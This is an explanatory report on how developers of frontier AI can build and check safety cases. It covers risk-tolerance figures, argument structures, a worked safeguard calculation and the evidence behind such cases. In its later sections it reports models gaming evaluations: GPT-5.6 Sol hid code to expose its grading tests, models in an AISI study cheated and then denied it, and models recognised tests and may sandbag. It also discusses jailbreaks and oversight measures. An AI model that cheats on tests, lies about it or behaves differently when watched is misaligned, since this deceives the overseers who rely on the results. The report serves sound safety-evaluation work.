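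HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. A risk in the top region is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever its benefits. HSE sets the lower boundary of this region at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society". Below 1 in a million a year for either group, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE usually requires no further action unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. Between these limits, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of its benefits, but only if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

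These figures are guidelines, and HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit for workers. What an operator must do therefore depends mostly on the ALARP duty, which requires judging when a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, gave inspectors of major chemical sites some figures for this judgement. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that operators might have to spend up to ten times the benefit when the risk is close to intolerable. On those figures, a £10 million safeguard that would save one life costs about six times its benefit, so an operator near the upper limit would probably have to install it, while one near the bottom of the tolerable region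 might not.

Limits on individual risk suit a factory better than an AI model. A system that killed 50 people in Britain every year would expose each of its roughly 69 million residents to an average annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, a level HSE considers broadly acceptable for an individual. Regulators therefore set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

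The guidance for chemical sites extends this limit to larger accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. An accident killing 1,000 or more people would then be intolerable above 1 in 100,000 a year and broadly acceptable at about 1 in 10 million. In Buhl and colleagues' sample claim, a risk of 1 in 10 million a year for an event on that scale is already unacceptable. Their figure is only an illustration, but it is a hundred times stricter than the limit HSE's reasoning would give for a chemical site.

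There is no standard figure, however. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

AI developers mostly avoid such figures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define capability thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. These are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as OpenAI's tier for models that help novices make known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 let them define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors.

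Developers have a good reason for the substitution. They can test whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but they have few past incidents from which to estimate how often someone would use the explanation to kill people. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on possible attackers. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

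Skipping the first step causes problems. A model gets the same score on a chemistry test whether it is available to a hundred vetted scientists or a hundred million anonymous customers, but the risk differs. The score also doesn't account for how many people want to carry out an attack or how well society could defend itself. A threshold that ignores these facts can be too strict or too lax. Readers also can't tell from it whether the company has accepted ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from chemical weapons.

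*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this gap in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The reviewers gave the framework some credit for this definition, but only 16% overall for setting a risk tolerance. The framework did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that harm or state the maximum risk OpenAI would accept.

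Some developers assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline. This makes sense for cyberattacks, which also happen without AI, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that different developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times the original level. A claim about marginal risk should therefore name a fixed baseline and give the increase as an absolute number.

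### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Legal definitions of severe harm help a developer choose which events to make claims about, but are of little use in deciding what probability of those events is acceptable. HSE's criterion for industrial sites is the only one in the table that gives a frequency.

| Definition | Harm | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | A "foreseeable and material risk" |
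| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Harm large enough to affect the EU as a whole | No figure |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No figure |
| HSE, for a major industrial site | 50 or more deaths in one event | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

If M helped someone carry out an attack that killed 200 people, the attack could be a catastrophe under Californian law and still fall short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. A developer that built its claims around the company definition could miss events that California requires it to consider. The European definition extends to harm to fundamental rights, which a death count can't measure, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that capability thresholds are also poorly suited to such harm. The developer would have to choose its own measure and defend it.

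### Turning a harm limit into a failure rate

The threshold of 1 in 20,000 in the claim about M comes from HSE's limit for industrial sites. HSE warns that this limit may not be valid for very different risks, so a developer borrowing it would have to defend the choice. It could then work out how often the chemistry filter may fail, on these assumptions:

1. The yearly chance that M makes possible any event killing 50 or more people must stay below 1 in 5,000.
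2. The developer shares this limit equally between chemical attacks, biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, which leaves 1 in 20,000 for each.
3. In a year, 200 customers seriously try to get M's help with a chemical attack.
4. Of those who succeed in getting it, 1 in 1,000 goes on to kill at least 50 people in an attack that would not otherwise have happened.
5. A customer who gets past the filter does not show others how.

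If M had no filter, all 200 customers would get help, and the developer would expect 200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years. To bring this down to 1 in 20,000, the filter may fail against a fraction of customers no larger than:

(1/20,000) ÷ 0.2 = 1/4,000

So over the year, the filter may let through at most 1 in 4,000 of the customers who are planning an attack, however many times each one tries. If each customer makes 20 attempts, all with the same independent chance of success, the filter can fail on only about 1 attempt in 80,000.

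The second assumption matters because a developer could otherwise use the whole limit several times over. American rocket launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total.

The third and fourth assumptions are the weakest. If there were 2,000 would-be attackers instead of 200, and 1 in 100 of those who got help succeeded, the permitted failure rate would fall from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400,000. Capability tests might help the developer check the fourth assumption by measuring how useful M's advice would be, but they cannot measure how many customers are planning an attack. Writing out the calculation is useful even with rough inputs, because a regulator with better intelligence about attackers can replace the estimate of 200 and see whether the filter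 is still good enough.

### Who should choose the threshold

At present developers mostly choose their own thresholds. They know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks when a new danger appears. Committing to a threshold before testing also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. But the company profits from a release while strangers bear much of the risk, so it has a reason to set a lenient threshold. It could also meet a strict threshold on paper by using optimistic estimates, such as assuming 200 attackers when 2,000 would be more realistic.

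Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A regulator can hold every company to the same level of risk and ask intelligence agencies about possible attackers. It would need enough expert staff to check the companies' estimates, and perhaps to make its own.

The case for letting a legislature decide is that the choice is only partly technical. Someone has to decide how many deaths to risk in exchange for cheaper software or faster medical research, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Layfield argued that public opinion should underlie such judgements. Voters can remove legislators who get it wrong, but legislatures are slow, and a figure in a statute may stay in force after the evidence behind it is out of date.

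HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 shows how politicians and regulators can share the work. It comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. An expert committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances, and HSE turned it into general guidance. In a similar process for AI, elected politicians could decide how much risk of a mass-casualty event the public should bear, and the regulator could keep the estimates of attackers up to date. The developer would still set its own capability thresholds, but it would have to show that they keep the risk below the limit set by the politicians.

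## Building the argument from claim to evidence

The developer of model M can support its claim about chemical attacks by attacking its own chemistry filter, testing M on chemistry and asking experts how attackers behave. A reviewer must then be able to check each step from those results to the claim.

### Two notations for writing the argument down

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the top-level claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is the simpler of the two common notations. In CAE, an argument can support a claim with smaller claims as well as with evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE so that newcomers can follow it.

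Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has separate symbols for background that CAE users write into a claim or add as a side-claim. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Part of the argument about M would look like this in the two notations:

| CAE | GSN | Example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | The filter lets through at most 1 in 4,000 customers who are planning an attack |
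| Argument | Strategy | Consider each known way of getting past the filter in turn |
| Evidence | Solution | Records of testers' attempts to get past it |
| Wording of the claim | Context | M runs only as a paid online service |
| Side-claim | Assumption | Customers do not share successful methods |
| Side-claim | Justification | Why the known methods cover the ones attackers would use |

Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds of step. In a decomposition, the developer splits a claim into smaller claims that together cover it. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim with one that is easier to check, such as replacing "the model cannot help a novice plan a chemical attack" with "the model scores below a trained chemist on these 200 questions".

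Each step needs its own justification, because the lower claims can all be true while the claim above them is false. M's developer could prove its claims about chemical attacks, biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, but M could still exceed the overall limit if it also helped someone build a radiological weapon. A substitution fails if the 200 questions leave out the part of the work that novices find hardest.

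### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

A developer can use an inability argument only while the model lacks the dangerous capability. Goemans and colleagues call it the simplest and best understood kind of argument. It doesn't depend on any safeguard, so it still holds if someone steals the model or removes its filter, as long as the tests accounted for what that person could add to the model.

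Once the model has the dangerous capability, the developer can no longer rely on an inability argument and needs a safeguard argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the two arguments in this order. A developer normally can't make a safeguard argument for a model that customers can download.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and argues that it will consistently behave well. This argument matters most for harm that a model might cause without an attacker. The developer has to show that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, which is hard for a model like GPT-6 Astra that can recognise when someone is watching. Developers can also argue that people and other systems will oversee an untrusted model closely enough to prevent serious harm.

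A complete safety case often combines these arguments. The same model might be unable to help with nuclear weapons, need safeguards for chemistry, and need to be trustworthy enough to work on its developer's own code. An inability argument can also depend on some trust in the model, because it might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

### The 2024 template for a cyber inability argument

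Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at AISI, wrote out in full an argument that developers were already making implicitly. Its conclusion is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't skilled enough. They left "unacceptable" without a number, since they thought nobody could yet measure such a risk reliably. The argument has five steps:

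1. Split cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, list combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a data analyst or engineer with little security knowledge, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
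3. Replace that claim with claims about test scores. The tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a hidden string of characters in a target system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. Experiments with people at each skill level show what score would count as real help.
4. Run the tests in several ways, with the model working alone, with a person giving it hints, or with a novice using it as an assistant.
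5. Show that the testers got the model's best performance, by giving it tools and extra training, and that the model was not sandbagging.

The second step saves a lot of work because the developer concentrates on the attacks that need the least skill, reasoning that if a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

Goemans and colleagues also attached defeaters to the argument, which are reasons it might fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, and a government might have better data for training the model than the evaluators had. The researchers suggested having outsiders check the choice of tasks and setting thresholds cautiously enough to allow for some improvement after release.

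The branch for novel attacks is weaker. Goemans and colleagues support it with evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can quickly take the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim, which is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of a novel attack. The evidence shows that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond, but not that it would respond before serious harm occurred. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it would: an attack could do its damage too quickly, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. They leave both problems for a fuller safety case to address.

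### Which claims fail for the strongest models in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. In AISI's tests, models have completed a simulated attack on a computer network. The inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the capability to cause serious harm, fails for models this capable because the evidence no longer supports that claim.

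The claim about test scores fails first, because a model that can carry an attack through a whole network is very unlikely to score below an apprentice on separate exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. The claim that the model can't help a non-expert then loses its support. Success in a simulation doesn't prove that the model could break into a real power company, which may be harder to attack because its staff watch for intruders. But the developer has to prove that the model can't do so, and showing that the simulation was easier isn't enough.

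The second step's shortcut, which was to expect failure at hard attacks because the model failed at easy ones, also stops working once the model succeeds at the easy ones. Those successes don't show what harder attacks the model can carry out, so the developer would have to examine how it could help skilled criminals and governments, which the worked example left aside. Proof that testers tried hard enough is less urgent, since a success shows the capability however hard they tried.

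The template also doesn't cover attacks without a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues measured how much a model improves a person's skill, and described autonomous attacks as speculative. An OpenAI agent has since broken into Australia's Medicare portal, which makes such attacks less speculative. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AISI reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity" in an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 that removed the model's normal safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. A developer would need a separate claim for such behaviour, and measuring whether a model makes a data analyst better at hacking wouldn't help support it.

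The top-level claim about cyber risk could still be true of these models, but the developer would have to defend it by arguing from safeguards or trustworthiness. Developers can still use the 2024 argument for weaker models.

### A safeguard argument worked through

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that would be dangerous if it answered every request. The developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, checks customers' identities, screens requests and answers with separate classifiers, and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the safeguards, and updates its defences every 24 hours. The top-level claim is that, with these safeguards, the expected harm from the assistant stays below a threshold.

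In one model of harm, safeguards work by wasting an attacker's time. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. Success becomes more likely the longer the novice works, but novices give up at different points. If safeguards slow the work, more novices give up before they succeed.

The calculation needs three groups of inputs:

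- Experts estimate how many attempts there are each year (a), how much damage a successful one does (D), how long attackers persist, and how likely they are to succeed without the assistant.
- Capability tests help the experts estimate how likely attackers would be to succeed with an assistant that had no safeguards, and how many requests they would make per day (Q).
- A red team measures how much time it takes to get past the safeguards for a given number of requests, written E(r) for r requests.

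The expected harm in a year is then:

harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers spend on an attempt. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the harm calculated for a world without the assistant.

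The red team's results enter through a second equation:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who needs r requests and can make Q a day would take r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker would need a further E(r) days to get past them and have the same chance of success.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, and for each day of useful help, an attacker must spend three more days evading safeguards. An attacker who persists for 60 days then gets 15 days of help. The chances of success below are invented.

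| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Success with no assistant | Success with unsafeguarded assistant | Success with safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 90 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 240 days | 10 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.19** | **1.40** | **0.28** |

Safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks the assistant would add each year from 1.21 to 0.09, or by about 93%. But 0.09 is still 1,800 times the limit of 1 in 20,000 in the claim about M, so a developer with these figures could not make that claim.

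The answer also depends heavily on the red team. Suppose real attackers spend only one day on evasion for each day of help, and that unhindered help gives them a 0.5% chance of success after 30 days and a 2.5% chance after 120. The assistant would then add 0.51 attacks a year, more than five times the earlier estimate.

Clymer and colleagues devote much of their safety case to arguing that the red team's results are more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. The developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The red team can attempt the requests in any order, while a real attacker would need the answers in a useful sequence. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this time to the main results.

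The safeguards could also become less effective after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks. The developer promises to keep testing, and to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices needed time to carry out an attack, so a one-month response would be quick enough.

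They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and admit that some of its assumptions are false. A developer can choose cautious versions of these assumptions, but if every choice is very cautious, the calculation may raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. They also warn that the argument is hard to make when an attacker has many possible routes to harm, needs only a few requests, or can act within days. Some cyberattacks fit that description, so a developer that can no longer make an inability argument for cyber risks may find that this safeguard argument doesn't work well either.

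Some of the case's supporting evidence is thin. The only evidence that the test requests represent what real attackers would ask, and that the estimates are cautious, is "expert assessment". The evidence that the developer will act within a month is its own policy, although Goemans and colleagues had listed developers' incentive to keep a product on the market as a reason for doubt. The developer must also show that the assistant adds no serious risk by any route other than helping novices, a group that excludes well-funded criminals and governments.

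Feakins and colleagues would start the argument earlier. A model knows about weapons because its training data covered them, so they would first have the developer record whether it could remove that knowledge. The developer would then add training and guardrails to reduce what remained, and name the person who accepted the residual risk. Their example, in GSN, covers two hazards, weapons capabilities and a model that hides its real aims, and sets out controls for each during development, at release and afterwards. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues mention filtering the training data, but they doubt that it works well because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses.

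The criticism is right about the omission, since a developer might have avoided part of the danger before needing any safeguard. But the calculation is still needed, because some dangerous knowledge will probably survive the filtering and the developer will have to show how well the safeguards contain it.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has published arguments of this general kind about real models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current version, the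 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets rules for regular Risk Reports and outside reviews of them.

Each Anthropic Risk Report covers the company's models together. In the first, Anthropic aimed to assess how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the measures that limit them, and focused on the few risks it considered most important. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 report describes, for each risk, the relevant models, their capabilities and behaviour, the mitigations and the overall level of risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers the position on 15 July, including an internal model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

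Anthropic states its conclusions about risk as verbal ratings, which are hard to test without a numerical rate. It judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it rated the risks from automated AI research and from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty about the weapons rating.

Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic also found that its models pass a "societal cost-benefit test" because the benefits of using them currently outweigh the risks. Passing this test doesn't show that the risk is low, since a model with fairly high risk could pass if its benefits were large enough.

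The weakest step is probably the decomposition. rud.is points out that offensive cyber has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own in the August report, although it influenced more of the document's changes than anything else, including those to the misalignment rating and the monitoring measures. A reader could accept every rating and still not know how much risk the models add by helping people carry out cyberattacks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the first report, had already proposed a section called "Risks Not Considered", where Anthropic would explain each omission. Such a section would supply the justification that a CAE diagram requires when a developer splits a claim into parts.

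The argument about automated research also contains a weak substitution. Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning models score so near the top that the results no longer separate a capable model from a much more capable one. Those scores provide little support for a "low" rating, so Anthropic has to rely more on other evidence and on judgement.

### Does writing a safety case distort the evidence?

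In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues against making safety cases the main thing companies disclose. He thinks researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will reason badly about whether it is. The problem is worse because the company would very likely go ahead even without a good case, and would want the safety case to make it look responsible.

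He would have companies collect the evidence first. The risk report he proposes would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and any danger that the evidence can't rule out. It would give the strongest arguments on both sides but wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts without a financial interest would review it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, had a similar worry about people who assume safety from the start. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he recalls that his review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

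Greenblatt addresses the main objection to his own proposal, which concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about catastrophic risk will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Sparse evidence counts against a company that must make a safety case, but in a risk report it can be mistaken for a lack of danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that anyone would stop them for it. He suggests that developers could include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it.

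A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog doubts that changing the name would matter much, since a company that wants to play down a danger can do so in either document. Feakins and colleagues answer that developers making a proper safety case already gather evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written at the end to justify a release.

Anthropic's reports offer some support for Greenblatt's approach. In one version of its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models. A company trying only to win an argument might have left this out. Still, this is limited evidence because it comes from one company, and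 Anthropic chose which risks to rate.

Whether a safety case or a risk report is better probably depends on what happens when a developer fails to make its case. A comment on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* notes that the situation looks different if someone evaluates safety cases and can restrict a company's work as a result. A regulator that can refuse a release needs the developer to defend a conclusion. None of the main American or European rules gives a regulator that power before release, so a frank collection of evidence may be more useful to outsiders than a polished argument under those rules.

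### Two broader ways to build the case

Feakins and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could build on wider assurance frameworks, such as the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument that Ibrahim Habli and co-authors proposed in 2025. The developer considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, connects the technical argument with the people and organisations around the system, and follows established safety practice. For M, the argument would start from the whole service, which includes M's knowledge of chemistry, who reviews flagged customers and what the reviewers do next. This could expose a weakness that tests of the model would miss, such as a reviewer with too many alerts to read. It would also make the safety case longer and harder to review, and Haddon-Cave listed "bureaucratic length" among the faults of the military cases he examined.

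In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published a method for building safety cases, intended for developers who don't know which form of argument to use. They classify claims, arguments and evidence, and provide templates and four reusable patterns. The patterns cover capabilities that a developer discovers only through testing, comparisons with no correct answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on a threshold. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Nobody may ever have certified how well human officials do this work, so the developer might have to argue that the system is no worse than the officials.

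Such a comparison needs the same kind of justification as any other substitution. The developer would have to show that the officials are a suitable baseline and that the bids in the test resemble the ones the system will receive. A template can remind the developer to give these reasons, but a reviewer still has to decide whether they are good enough.

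## Gathering evidence that a reviewer can rely on

A reviewer who accepts the structure of M's safety case still has to decide whether to believe the evidence supporting it. Lee and colleagues sort safety-case evidence into seven overlapping families, including test results, studies of a model's internal workings, expert judgement and data from real use. Each can mislead in a different way, so the reviewer needs different records to check each.

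### Capability tests and the effort behind them

In a capability test, the developer gives the model tasks and scores the results. A success shows that the model can do the task, provided it did not cheat. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have written poor prompts, given the model too few tools or stopped too early. **Capability elicitation** is the effort to get the best performance a model can give, so that a test does not understate its abilities.

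Suppose M solves a difficult chemistry problem on 5% of attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will usually record a failure. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one correct answer, although he would still have to recognise it. In June 2026, AISI found that models' scores in software, mathematics, medicine and cyber tasks also changed with the amount of computation it let them use, according to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*.

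Some people are also better than others at getting useful answers from a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices access to several models and set them problems to solve at a computer. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them. A developer who measured only the novices' scores would have underestimated what the models could contribute.

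To check elicitation, a reviewer can ask for evidence that extra effort had stopped improving results, such as scores that levelled off as the testers allowed more attempts. A second team can also try to beat the first team's score. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up the company's coding software. These made refusals or an unfamiliar setup less likely to hold the model back.

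### When the test itself is faulty

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from open-source software. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests hidden from the model check whether the fix works. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. Developers widely used the scores to track progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). One test rejected any fix that did not contain a function with a particular name, although the problem never mentioned that name. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

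OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole set. But if all 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve honestly, even a perfect model would score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the gap between that score and 100% may have come from faults in the test.

The audit also found an error that raises scores instead of lowering them. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which it must have seen in training. Researchers call this contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on release notes that revealed a detail the tests required.

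Faulty tests are a greater danger to an inability argument than contamination, because they can hide a capability the model has. A reviewer should read a sample of the failed tasks to see whether the model's answers were really wrong. To check for contamination, the reviewer can test whether the model can recite the answers, and can add unpublished tasks.

### How cheating changed one estimate from 11 hours to 270

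METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

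METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several informative long tasks have no data left |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | The model may have skipped the work that the task was meant to measure |

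METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, so a developer could have accurately reported the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours and still misled a regulator. METR considered none of the estimates robust. It had few long tasks even before it discarded any attempts. When METR (2026) expanded its test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was reasonable, but a safety case that cites it should make clear that METR did not base it on a reliable measurement of its own.

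*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks, and that most denied it when asked. How often a model cheats also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. The security company Gray Swan measured 4.1% for the same model in its own scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model cheated should therefore read the test transcripts rather than rely on the model's account or on a rate from another benchmark.

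### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which can make test results a poor guide to its behaviour after release.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use, drawn from conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, with Google's score rising from 0.76 to 0.87.

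These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test when nobody asks them about it. Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks that it might be in a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

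A model might behave better during a test than it otherwise would. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found some evidence of this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. But the study did not find that suspicion systematically changed the outcome.

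Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models in which OpenAI found the opposite pattern. The company tested whether the models respected warnings and compared the results with similar real sessions in its coding tool. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. What the models thought OpenAI was testing seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that they had matched the tests to real sessions only roughly.

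A reviewer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report each test's results together with how recognisable the test is. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that developers should also report what models think a test is measuring. If the developer has records of real use, the reviewer can ask for a comparison like OpenAI's.

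### Trials of how much a model helps people

The calculation for M's chemistry filter assumed that 1 in 1,000 customers who got help would carry out a deadly attack. Test questions can't establish such a figure, because an attacker also has to do physical work. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people access to a model and compare their success with that of people without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no technical instruction, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know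 which group each sample came from.

The main measure of success was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The null result does not prove that the models gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

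Some of the other results favoured the AI group. Its members were more successful at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

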